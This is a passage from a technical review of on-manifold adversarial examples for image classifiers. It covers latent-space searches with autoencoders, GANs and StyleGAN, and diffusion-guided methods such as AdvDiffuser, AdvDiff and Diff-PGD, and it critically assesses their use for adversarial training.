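$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32 = 2, because the data spread equally in two directions. Variances of 4, 1 and 0 give 25/17 ≈ 1.5.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% under attack, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. For a standard ImageNet network, it was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, gave similarly high values, even for a prompt of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment because volume generally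 grows exponentially with dimension.

They argue that this explains why small perturbations work, because if the "cat" region nearly fills image space, every photograph of a dog is close to it. In a simplified model, the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed randomly in D-dimensional space. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds an average of 1/6 to its squared distance from a random point, since that is the expected squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1. With D = 3,072, the missing dimensions add about 509 to the squared distance when d = 20, but only 2 when d = 3,060.

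Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, more robust networks tended to have lower-dimensional regions, as predicted. The sampling method probably accounts for some of this correlation. Each sample starts as noise and is changed only until it reaches the threshold, so if a network needs only a tiny change, the samples keep nearly all the variety of the original noise. The measured dimension then partly reflects how close the region was to the starting noise, which the dimension is supposed to explain.

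Salvatore and colleagues did not measure errors on natural images, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the on-manifold errors found on spheres and with generators. But they agree with Stutz and colleagues that an enormous space of unnatural inputs surrounds the natural ones, and that ordinary training leaves the classifier's behaviour there almost unconstrained. Realistic generated images vary in only a few dozen directions, so training on them can do little to constrain the classifier in the thousands of others. This would explain why latent training left accuracy under PGD at 0.03% on ImageNet. Even PGD-style training has only partly solved the problem. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for real images, and the search from noise ended in a recognisable dog, horse or deer for only a few of their lowest-dimensional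 classes.

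## Searching the latent space of autoencoders and GANs

Before diffusion models became common, researchers found on-manifold adversarial examples by searching the latent spaces of autoencoders and GANs. Later diffusion methods replaced the generator but kept the same basic search loop and had many of the same problems.

### The basic search

Take a training image x with label y, an encoder E, a decoder G and a target model with parameters θ. The search runs as follows:

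1. Encode the image to get its latent code, z = E(x).
2. Add a change δ to the code, starting from zero or a small random vector.
3. Decode z + δ, run the target model on the resulting image and measure the loss against y.
4. Pass the gradient of the loss back through the target model and the decoder to δ.
5. Move δ a short way along the gradient, and shrink it if its length exceeds a limit η.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then train the target model on the final image with the label y.

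Steps 3 to 5 are PGD applied to the code instead of the pixels:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\eta\left(\delta^t + \alpha\,\frac{g^t}{\lVert g^t\rVert}\right), \qquad g^t = J_G^{\top}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, G(z+\delta^t), y)$$

α is the step size, and Π_η shortens any vector longer than η to length η. Each entry of the matrix J_G is the rate at which one pixel changes with one number in the code. Multiplying the pixel gradient by this matrix removes every part of the gradient that the decoder cannot produce.

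The two-input classifier from the previous section shows how searching the latent space keeps an attack on the manifold. The classifier outputs +1 only if x₁ + 10x₂ exceeds 0.5, and natural inputs have x₂ = 0, so a suitable decoder is G(z) = (z, 0). Suppose the code is 0.8 and the label is +1. The loss rises fastest in the direction (−1, −10), so an attack on the raw inputs would mostly change x₂. The decoder's output always has x₂ = 0, so an attack on the code can only follow the −1 component and reduce x₁. With steps of 0.2, the code moves from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.4, and the classifier gets the natural input (0.4, 0) wrong.

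The training objective is the earlier min-max formula with the inner search moved to the latent space:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\eta} L\big(\theta,\, G(E(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Many versions also train on the original images. Some replace the hard limit η with a penalty on the length of δ, as *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) does with a VAE for rows of a table. Every version copies the label yᵢ to the new image, so every permitted code must decode to an image of that class. Stutz and colleagues trained one generator per class for this reason.

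### Starting from random codes

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, needed no starting image. They chose a class y, drew a random code z⁰ and searched near it, using a GAN that takes the class as a second input. This type of GAN, called AC-GAN, comes with an auxiliary classifier c that learns to recognise the class of real and generated images. To make the target model f mistake an image of class y for class y′, they minimised

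$$-\log f(y'\mid G(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\,0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2\log c(y\mid G(z,y))$$

The first term falls as the target model becomes more confident in the wrong class. The second term is zero as long as each of the m numbers in the code stays within ε of its starting value. Without this term, searches from different starting codes might all end at the same image. The third term favours images that the auxiliary classifier still assigns to class y.

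The auxiliary classifier can be wrong too, so Song and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to label the images. Five workers labelled each image, and an attack counted as successful only if the majority chose the intended class. *AT-GAN* (2019) also points out that an image can be unrealistic even when the auxiliary classifier assigns it the intended class.

The latent search succeeded 88.8% of the time against an MNIST classifier with a certified defence, meaning a proof that pixel changes of up to 0.1 can fool it on at most 5.8% of images. The results are consistent because the proof covers only these small pixel changes. The search also succeeded 85.2% of the time against the adversarially trained MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, compared with 10.4% for the best published pixel attack.

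The failures matter more for training. When the intended digit was a 1, workers agreed with the label for only 48.3% of the images made to fool one certified classifier and 57.3% of those made to fool another, so about half of these images would have been mislabelled training examples.

Song and colleagues did not retrain on their examples, but Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues did in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021). Accuracy on attacked images rose from about 15% to 85%, but accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 99.5% to 98.2% on MNIST, from 97.8% to 96.4% on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and from 98.0% to 96.9% on CelebA. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the drop to poor image quality, which they argue results from searching for images on which two classifiers disagree. The mislabelled images probably also lowered accuracy if nobody removed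 them before training.

### Learning which changes to allow

A limit on the latent code is supposed to admit only changes that preserve the label, but ordinary autoencoder training does nothing to ensure this. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained the generator on examples of permitted changes instead. Each training pair consists of an image x and an altered version of it, such as the same picture in fog. The encoder of their conditional VAE sees both images and compresses the alteration into a code z. The decoder g receives z and x, and learns to reproduce the altered image. The permitted versions of any new image x are then

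$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\,g(z,x) : \lVert z\rVert \le \epsilon\,\}$$

with z rescaled so that typical alterations follow a standard normal distribution. To choose ε, they took the smallest radius that contained the codes of all the altered images in a held-out set. Because the decoder starts from the real image, it has to reproduce only the alteration, and Wong and Kolter say that this avoids the usual blurriness of VAEs. The drawback is that someone must collect the pairs.

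They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with twelve kinds of severe corruption, including blur, snow and pixelation. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a latent PGD attack at a radius of 10.2. "New corruptions" are three kinds not used in training.

| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | New corruptions | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
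| Corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Generator, random codes | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
| Generator, searched codes | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

The generator improved accuracy on corrupted images, but the adversarial search did not add to that gain. Results with random and searched codes differed by at most 0.3 points in the first three columns. The search helped only under attack, and that attack used the same generator as training.

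Wong and Kolter got a similar result in a second experiment, where they trained models to segment photographs by material, using a thousand scenes that each appear under 25 lighting conditions. On ordinary test photographs, training on all the real lighting conditions gave the best accuracy, 45.2%, compared with 41.7% for searched codes and 41.5% for random ones. Under the strongest latent attack, searched codes did best, at 35.4%, compared with 27.1% for the real photographs.

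Stutz and colleagues found that searching for the worst transformation beat random transformations on images of letters and clothes, so the search can improve ordinary accuracy in some settings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a similar learned model of natural variation. Two of its algorithms train on the variation with the highest loss, and a third draws several at random for diversity.

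### A manifold without a neural generator

*On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (Mahler, Berry and colleagues, 2023) replaces the neural generator with diffusion maps, a geometric method unrelated to diffusion models. The method connects the training images in a network, with stronger links between more similar images, and adjusts for regions where images are sparse. It then finds the functions that vary most smoothly across the network and uses them as coordinates on the manifold.

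The brightness of each pixel is also a function on this network, so a combination of the smooth functions can approximate it. Extending that approximation to new inputs gives the Nyström projection, which moves any input to roughly the nearest point on the manifold. Each step of the search computes the ordinary pixel gradient and keeps only the part that runs along the manifold. It then moves the image in that direction and projects it back onto the manifold. The search stops when the classifier misclassifies the image.

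Mahler and colleagues tried this on computer-rendered vehicles seen from known camera angles. They trained a classifier on views from 10 to 30 degrees above the horizontal. Starting from a pickup truck at 30 degrees, the search reached a misclassified view at 39.4 degrees. The method outputs the angle along with the image, so a person can see that the higher camera position caused the error.

The part of the gradient along the manifold was several orders of magnitude shorter than the full gradient. These images have 49,152 pixel values and the manifold has two dimensions, so a random vector projected onto the manifold would shrink by a factor of only about 157. This suggests that the loss gradient is closer to perpendicular to the manifold than a random vector would be. The right angles that Stutz and colleagues measured could not establish this.

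Mahler and colleagues did not show a training benefit. They gave the geometric method views that the classifier never saw in training, which they say rules out using the resulting examples for adversarial training. The method also relied on views one degree apart, and ordinary photo collections do not cover their subjects that densely.

### Changing StyleGAN layer by layer

Poursaeed and colleagues proposed Generative Adversarial Training, which uses StyleGAN. StyleGAN turns a random code into a separate set of style variables for each layer of the network that builds the image. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the top layers control the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers control the furniture, and the bottom layers control the colours and materials. StyleGAN also adds random noise at each layer to create fine detail.

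The search changes the style variables s, the noise variables n, or both. It pushes the classifier towards the class y_low that it considers least likely for the original image:

$$s^{t+1} = s^t - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_s L(\theta, G(s^t,n^t), y_{\text{low}})\big)$$

The update for n has the same form with a larger step. For LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, the step sizes were 0.004 for style and 0.2 for noise. To demonstrate the attack, Poursaeed and colleagues changed the top, middle or bottom six of StyleGAN's 18 layers. During training they changed two neighbouring layers at a time (1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on) to make the examples more varied. Changing the noise had barely visible effects, while changing the style could alter colours and poses or add and remove objects.

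Poursaeed and colleagues set no limit on the distance from the starting image. They kept only images that fooled the classifier within ten steps, and trained on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images. An earlier StyleGAN method by Gowal and colleagues changed only the fine layers, because coarse changes might alter the label. Poursaeed and colleagues reject this concern, and their human study mostly supports them. The majority label from three workers matched the intended class for 98.7% of style-based examples and 99.7% of noise-based ones. Workers judged 70.8% of the style-based images to be real photographs, compared with 74.7% of unmodified StyleGAN images.

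For segmentation and object detection, they used SPADE, a GAN that turns a label map into a picture. At each layer, SPADE multiplies the image features by a scale γ and adds a shift β. It computes both from the label map, separately for each location. The search changes γ and β in every layer to raise the loss of the segmentation model or detector. The original label map remains the correct answer.

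This search does not force the altered image to keep matching its segmentation map. To keep them matched, the method relies on taking small steps (0.001 for segmentation) and using only the first ten images from each search. The human study covered only the LSUN classification images, so it does not show whether object boundaries stayed in place.

The next table compares models before and after training. It reports average precision for detection and accuracy for the other tasks, both as percentages. "Attacked" means attacked by the same latent search.

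| Task | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes | 88.9 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| CelebA-HQ faces | 95.7 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 76.4 |
| Segmentation | 67.9 | 69.1 | 2.7 | 60.2 |
| Detection | 39.0 | 40.2 | 2.0 | 33.7 |

Accuracy on unaltered images rose in all five cases, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Training on a weak pixel attack of at most two steps lowered it by about half a point on LSUN and CelebA-HQ, so stopping the attack early does not explain the improvement. But Poursaeed and colleagues report no comparison with training on StyleGAN or SPADE images generated without a search. The extra generated data may account for some or all of the gains, since in Wong and Kolter's experiments training on random samples gave the same accuracy on unaltered images as training on searched ones.

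To test their method on shifted data, they trained a classifier to tell cars from cats on LSUN and tested it on ImageNet. Their training raised accuracy from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet and from 94.2% to 94.7% on LSUN. The gap between the two datasets shrank only from 2.8 to 2.7 points, so the training hardly reduced the effect of the shift.

The robustness results are more striking. The next table gives accuracy on LSUN under several attacks. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, the recolouring attack shifts colours, and the perceptual attack limits how much the image changes, as measured by a neural network.

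| Training | Unaltered | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN examples | 89.5 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 52.3 | 28.9 |
| PGD examples | 81.2 | 56.7 | 5.1 | 37.9 | 2.8 |
| Perceptual examples | 72.4 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 30.1 |

Poursaeed and colleagues report that their StyleGAN-based training averages 42.1% accuracy under unseen attacks and perceptual training averages 36.5%, but these averages cover different sets of attacks. On the three attacks that neither method trained on, the averages are 46.5% and 43.0%. The StyleGAN-trained classifier has a larger lead, 17 points, on unmodified images.

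The 39.4% under PGD is surprising, because both Stutz et al. and Xiao et al. found that latent training gave almost no protection against pixel attacks. The noise variables may explain the difference. StyleGAN adds noise at every layer, so searching over it allows far more varied and finer changes than searching a short latent code, and some of these changes may resemble pixel noise. The attack may also have been weak. Poursaeed et al. do not state its perturbation limit or number of steps, so the figure is not directly comparable with robustness results from other work.

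### Training the generator to fool a segmentation model

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *AdvSPADE*, had already used SPADE against segmentation models, but without searching separately for each image. They added an attack term to SPADE's own training loss, so that the generator itself learns to make pictures that the target model segments badly:

$$\min_{G,E}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{SPADE}}(G,E) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \ell_{\text{Dice}}(S(G(z,m)),\, m)\big]$$

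Here m is the label map and S is the fixed target model. The Dice loss ℓ is high when the predicted mask overlaps poorly with m, so minimising the second term makes the predictions worse. The other terms, which include a discriminator, keep the picture realistic. After training, a single pass through the generator turns a label map into an adversarial picture, and different values of z give different versions.

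On Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, the target model's mIoU was 0.756 on real photographs, 0.620 on ordinary SPADE pictures and 0.010 on AdvSPADE pictures. The FID rose only from 62.9 for SPADE to 67.3 for AdvSPADE, so by that measure the AdvSPADE pictures were almost as realistic. When Shen and colleagues adapted Song and colleagues' latent search to SPADE, mIoU fell only to 0.461. They attribute this to the short latent code of 256 numbers.

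To check the labels, they showed workers pictures paired with either the correct label map or a wrong one. Workers judged 94.4% of the Cityscapes pairs correctly and 98.0% of the pairs from ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes. This shows that the pictures broadly matched their maps, but the test is too coarse to detect a kerb or a pedestrian that has shifted by a few pixels.

Retraining the generator also weakens the argument that its images are on-manifold. A latent search can produce only images that the original generator could produce, whereas a retrained generator can learn to hide pixel patterns that exploit the particular target model. However, at least part of the effect was not specific to one model, since on ADE20K the mIoU of four models that the generator had not trained against fell from 0.32–0.41 to 0.08–0.11.

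The evidence from training on these pictures is weak. Shen and colleagues trained a Cityscapes model on them for 50 epochs (passes through the data), and PGD then succeeded on only 1.8% of images. Against the original model, PGD with a limit of 8/255 had succeeded on 22.2% of real photographs. But they counted an attack as a success only if the model misclassified more than 95% of the pixels, so a model that got 90% wrong would count as having resisted. They report neither the retrained model's mIoU under attack nor its accuracy on unaltered photographs, so the experiment cannot show whether the training improved segmentation.

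### Where latent search breaks

The basic search assumes that decoding an image's latent code returns the same image, but in practice the reconstruction is inexact. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that it loses fine texture and can alter what the image shows. The target model may then fail on the reconstruction, or the label copied from the original may be wrong, before the search has changed the code.

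Khine and colleagues reduce the problem by adding only the difference between two reconstructions to the original image:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + G(z+\delta) - G(z)$$

Errors that appear in both reconstructions cancel, so the original texture survives. But the sum is no longer an output of the generator, so the generator no longer ensures that the image is realistic. Song and colleagues avoided reconstruction by starting from random codes, but this gives up the known label of a real image.

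The search misses every failure that the generator cannot depict, and it can also find failures caused by the generator's flaws. The Cityscapes model's mIoU fell by 0.136 on ordinary SPADE pictures, before any attack. Some of that drop must come from differences between SPADE pictures and real photographs, and a search for high loss will favour pictures that exaggerate those differences. Training on them may teach the model to cope with SPADE's flaws instead of with real streets.

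Small changes to the latent code can also cause large changes in the image. Wong and Kolter explain why training a VAE does not prevent this. Suppose the decoder's error is zero everywhere except for a narrow triangular spike at z = 0, with height a and width 2/a². The spike's area is 1/a, so it adds less than 1/a to the average error. With a = 10, the average error is below 0.1 while the largest is 10. Making the spike taller and narrower lowers the average further, so training on average error can leave the spike in place. Random sampling will rarely hit it, but an adversarial search may go straight to it if the bad image also has a high loss. Lowering the limit η does not help if the spike is close to the starting code.

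### A GAN search from 2026

Researchers have since applied the same loop to diffusion models. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025), for example, the search changes a diffusion model's starting noise, and training on the resulting images helped a detector of AI-generated images more than training on pixel attacks did. GANs are still faster because they produce an image in one pass, which matters because adversarial training needs many images.

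*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen et al., 2026) uses this advantage to protect face recognition against edits that change a person's apparent age, pose or expression. It first finds the StyleGAN3 code of a face with an encoder, refines the code by gradient descent, and then adjusts the generator to reproduce that face accurately. The search starts at a random point within a ball of radius β around the code, then lowers the similarity between the features of the edited face and those of another photograph of the same person. β has to be small enough that people still recognise the face.

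The training loss is a weighted sum of the losses on ordinary photographs, faces edited by a short version of the search, and edited faces with PGD noise added. Shapira and colleagues fine-tuned existing recognition models on 52,269 pairs of photographs. Accuracy under their own attack rose by up to 28.6%, while other defences raised it by at most 6.0%. Accuracy rose by up to 46.3% under DiffPrivate, a diffusion-based attack that they did not use in training.

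The larger gain may not come from the latent search. DiffPrivate becomes much less effective after JPEG compression, which mainly removes faint pixel patterns, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that DiffPrivate adds hidden pixel noise to its visible edits. The PGD part of their training targets this kind of noise. Their test sets are also small, with 216 pairs of photographs from one dataset and 156 from another, and both headline gains come from the best of several settings. They aimed to make the models resist attacks, and on ordinary photographs they sought only to preserve the models' existing accuracy.

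## Steering a diffusion model while it removes noise

A GAN makes its image in one pass, so a search has to change the latent code and generate a new image for each attempt. A diffusion model takes dozens or hundreds of denoising steps. In adversarial guidance, the sampler uses these steps to nudge the unfinished image towards something the target model gets wrong. This doesn't require a starting photograph or retraining the generator.

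### One extra term in the sampler

Let q(x|y) be the distribution of natural images with label y, and let L(x, y) be the loss of a fixed target model. To get natural images of class y with the difficult ones over-represented, we can multiply the probability of each image by a factor that grows with its loss:

$$\tilde q(x\mid y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; q(x\mid y)\,\exp\big(\lambda L(x,y)\big)$$

The number λ sets the strength of the preference, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Z does not depend on x, so it disappears from the gradient:

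$$\nabla_x \log \tilde q(x\mid y) = \nabla_x \log q(x\mid y) + \lambda\,\nabla_x L(x,y)$$

The first term on the right is called the score. It shows how to change each pixel to make the image more plausible, and a diffusion model already supplies it: the predicted noise ε̂ is the score multiplied by −√(1−ᾱₜ). Sampling from the new distribution therefore takes one change to the usual noise prediction:

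$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{adv}} = \hat\epsilon - \lambda\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} L$$

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the factor exp(λL) equals 1/p^λ, where p is the probability that the target model assigns to the correct class. For example, suppose two photographs of dogs are equally plausible, but the target model assigns "dog" a probability of 99% for the easy one and 10% for the hard one. At λ = 0, the sampler produces both equally often. At λ = 1, it produces the hard one about 10 times as often as the easy one, and at λ = 2, about 98 times as often.

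A third image, a smear of colours, is a million times less plausible than either photograph, and the target model gives "dog" a probability of 0.01% for it. At λ = 1, the smear is only about 1% as common as the easy photograph. At λ = 2 it is as common as the hard photograph, and at λ = 3 it is a thousand times more common than that photograph. A small λ gives mostly ordinary images that the model already handles, while a large λ lets a high enough loss outweigh any implausibility.

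### Why the gradient needs an estimate of the finished image

The derivation describes finished images, but the sampler needs a push at every noise level. At step t the exact push is

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\lambda L(x_0,y)) \,\big|\, x_t\big]$$

which averages over every clean image x₀ that could lie behind the noisy image xₜ. Computing that average would mean finishing the picture many times at each step. The usual shortcut evaluates the loss once, on the average clean image. Tweedie's formula gives this average directly from the score:

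$$\hat x_0 = \mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t] = \frac{x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log q(x_t\mid y)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Replacing the score with the noise prediction turns this into the clean estimate that DDIM already computes at every step, so the estimate needs no extra computation. The gradient does need more, because the loss must be backpropagated through the denoising network to xₜ.

The loss is computed on an estimate of the clean image because the target model learned from clean images, and its output on near-static means little. Using the noisy image directly would also make the push the wrong size. Suppose an "image" is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the loss equals that number. Steering with strength λ should then produce a normal distribution with mean λ. Early in sampling, where ᾱ = 0.01, the noisy version should have mean 0.1λ, so the right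 push is 0.1λ. The clean estimate here is 0.1xₜ, and the gradient of its loss with respect to xₜ, multiplied by λ, is also 0.1λ. Computing the loss on xₜ itself gives a push of λ, which is ten times too large.

The shortcut is exact only in simple cases like this one. Early in sampling, many different pictures could have produced the same noisy image, and their average is blurry. The loss on that blurry average may bear little relation to the loss on any of the sharp pictures.

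### AdvDiffuser

In 2023, Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser*, presented an early guidance method that does not follow this derivation. It puts a small PGD attack inside each denoising step, and it can either invent an image or vary a given photograph. For a photograph with label y, it works as follows:

1. Run Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions a classifier relied on for class y, and scale the result into a mask m with values from 0 to 1.
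2. Start from random noise and take one denoising step with a diffusion model conditioned on y.
3. Run PGD on the partly denoised image to raise the target classifier's loss. Stop as soon as the classifier errs, and keep the total change below a limit that shrinks along with the diffusion noise.
4. Add the right amount of noise for this step to the original photograph, and paste it over the attacked image where the mask is high.
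5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

Step 4 blends the two images pixel by pixel:

$$x_{t-1} = m\odot x^{\text{photo}}_{t-1} + (1-m)\odot x^{\text{attacked}}_{t-1}$$

The object therefore stays close to the photograph, and most of the change goes into the background. But the mask comes from the classifier under attack, so if that classifier recognises boats by the water around them, the mask will protect the water and leave the boat open to change.

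On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, AdvDiffuser reduced the accuracy of three adversarially trained classifiers to between 0.2% and 0.6%, while pixel attacks limited to 4/255 left it at 29% to 38%. AdvDiffuser's images had an FID of about 26 to 27, compared with about 49 for the pixel-based attack with the best image quality. On CelebA faces generated from scratch, AdvDiffuser fooled a robust gender classifier 99.1% of the time with an FID of 8.4, compared with 91.1% and an FID of 15.6 for the GAN search of Song and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues list "attack success rates" of about 10% to 12% against robust classifiers, but these figures make sense only as the accuracy that remained after the attack.

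Chen and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on their samples. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The comparison model in the last row was trained on pixel attacks within a fixed Euclidean distance.

| Training images | Unaltered | Pixel attack, 8/255 | Recolouring | Perceptual | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs | 81.8 | 8.0 | 39.0 | 35.6 | 1.5 |
| Made from scratch | 61.2 | 22.8 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 6.8 |
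| Both | 67.0 | 12.3 | 35.0 | 30.6 | 2.4 |
| Pixel attacks | 90.2 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training of the same architecture gives 94.7% accuracy on unaltered images, so training on guided samples failed to improve accuracy and instead lowered it by between 13 and 33 points. The classifiers did gain real resistance to the perceptual attack, while the pixel-trained model has none. Chen and colleagues don't report a classifier trained on unguided samples from the same diffusion model, so the drop could come from the guidance, from wrong labels or from a weak generator. Training on samples made from scratch gave the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, and those are also the samples with no photograph to keep the label correct.

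### AdvDiff

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, object that PGD has no place in a sampler. A diffusion model draws from a distribution, and forcing each intermediate image towards maximum loss disrupts the draw. Their own rule stays closer to the derivation. They choose a wrong class yₐ for the target classifier to predict, let the class-conditional model take its normal step to x_{t−1}, and then add a correction:

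$$x_{t-1} \;\leftarrow\; x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, h, \qquad h = \nabla_x \log p_f(y_a\mid x)\ \text{ at } x = x_{t-1}$$

Here p_f is the probability the target classifier gives, and s plays the role of λ. The factor σₜ² comes from Bayes' rule. A normal denoising step draws from a Gaussian with variance σₜ². If log p_f is approximated as linear near the Gaussian's mean, multiplying the Gaussian by p_f shifts that mean by σₜ² times the gradient of log p_f. The correction therefore shrinks as the sampler's randomness does.

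The gradient is still computed on the noisy image. Dai and colleagues found that guidance has little effect in the early steps because the classifier cannot classify the noisy images. They suggest training a separate classifier that can.

AdvDiff also optimises the starting noise on a small scale. It classifies the finished image, adds the gradient of log p_f(yₐ|x₀) to the original noise and generates again, up to five times on ImageNet. AdvDiff has no mask for important regions, and relies on class conditioning and small steps to keep the label.

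Against an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, AdvDiff succeeded 99.8% of the time and took 9.2 seconds per image. Dai and colleagues' own version of AdvDiffuser succeeded 95.4% of the time and took 38.6 seconds. The unguided generator had an FID of 12.3, which rose to 16.2 with AdvDiff and 26.8 with AdvDiffuser. An untargeted version of AdvDiff lowers the probability of the true class without choosing a wrong one, which is the loss-raising form derived above. Its FID was 22.8, worse than the targeted version's 16.2, but its images fooled a different network, ResNet-152, 52.0% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the targeted images. This matters for training data because a mistake that two networks share is more likely to come from the picture than from a quirk of one network.

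Steering can change an image's class, which makes its label wrong. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to pick out MNIST digits that had turned into another digit. The participants flagged 102 of 1,000 AdvDiff images, compared with 425 for the GAN search. An error rate of about 10% is a large improvement but still high for a training set.

A short experiment in the appendix does train on the samples, using 1,000 guided digits per class. Accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits rose from 99.0% to 99.2%, which is too small a change to draw conclusions from. Accuracy under a new AdvDiff attack rose from 7.9% to about 32%, and under PGD from 0.7% to 16.8%. A classifier trained on PGD examples reached 79.2% under PGD but only 13.5% under AdvDiff, so each kind of training again helped most against its own attack. Dai and colleagues attribute the modest result to the unlimited supply of starting noise,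 which can always produce adversarial images the classifier hasn't seen.

### Running PGD through a denoising pass

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, reverse the arrangement. Their method, Diff-PGD, starts from a real photograph and runs ordinary PGD, but puts a diffusion model between the image and the classifier. Let D_K(x) stand for adding K steps' worth of noise to x and then removing it again. The update is

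$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(D_K(x^{t}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The classifier receives only the cleaned image. Faint pixel noise that the denoiser removes does not affect the loss, so the search has to find changes that survive denoising. After the last update, the method returns the cleaned image D_K(x) as the realistic adversarial example. The uncleaned x is also available, and is noisier but harder for a later denoising pass to repair.

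The diffusion model keeps nearly all of the photograph when K is small but can redraw parts of it when K is large. Xue and colleagues used K = 3 out of 50 sampling steps, with ten PGD updates of 2/255 within a limit of 16/255. In the pictures they show, the changes follow the shapes in the photograph, while plain PGD adds grain everywhere. A regional version confines the attack to an area that the user marks.

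They then added a diffusion-based purifier to the attacked ResNet-50. This defence adds noise to each input and removes it again before the network classifies the image. Plain PGD examples now succeeded 35% of the time, cleaned Diff-PGD images 72%, and uncleaned Diff-PGD images 88%.

Each update sends a gradient back through the whole chain of denoising steps, but Xue and colleagues found that they could treat the derivative of that chain as a constant. This halved the time and cut graphics memory use by 75%, while the success rate stayed high. They did not train a classifier on the resulting images. The method does suit training sets in one respect, because it changes a labelled photograph only slightly, so the copied label is more likely to be correct than one based only on a prompt.

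### Guidance methods from 2025

Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *DiffAdvMAP*, interpret the same product of two factors as Bayes' rule. The diffusion model supplies the prior over natural images, an adversarial constraint supplies the evidence, and the sampler draws from the posterior. They add a reconstruction constraint that ties the sample to a given image, so one method can cover several kinds of attack that earlier work handled separately. On ImageNet, they report a better trade-off between image quality, flexibility and transfer to other models than the unrestricted attacks they compared it with. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) and *NatADiff* (2025) also guide a diffusion model towards natural-looking adversarial images.

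### Deliberate practice

The best evidence that guided sampling can make useful training data comes from work that does not aim to fool anything. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, train image classifiers entirely on generated pictures and steer the generator towards pictures that the classifier is unsure about. In place of the loss they use the entropy of the classifier's output:

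$$H = -\sum_{k} f_k(\hat x_0)\,\log f_k(\hat x_0)$$

where f_k is the probability given to class k. They add the gradient of H to the score, with a strength ω, and evaluate it on the estimate of the finished image as the derivation recommends.

A mislabelled picture can have a high loss but a low entropy. Suppose the prompt was "cat", the generator drew a dog, and the classifier gives "dog" 99% and "cat" 1%. The loss is 4.6, so guidance by loss would steer towards such a picture. The entropy is only 0.06, compared with 0.69 for a picture that the classifier splits evenly between cat and dog. Entropy guidance is therefore unlikely to steer towards confident "errors" that are really wrong labels, though it may produce pictures that are ambiguous to people as well.

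Training begins on an ordinary generated dataset and continues until accuracy on a small set of real photographs stops improving. The generator then uses guidance from the current classifier to produce a batch of pictures, which are added to the dataset before training resumes. This cycle repeats each time accuracy stalls. Timing matters because pictures that the classifier got wrong when they joined the dataset had often been easier for it earlier in training. For the prompt "school bus", the early batches had odd colours, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints.

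With a fixed number of training iterations, 400,000 pictures matched the best result from 3 million unguided ones on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with a hundred classes. On the full ImageNet, 640,000 pictures beat 13 million unguided ones. A guided picture takes 1.82 times as long to generate, so even if all 640,000 were guided, generating them would take about one-eleventh of the time. Only generation time is saved, because training took equally long in both cases.

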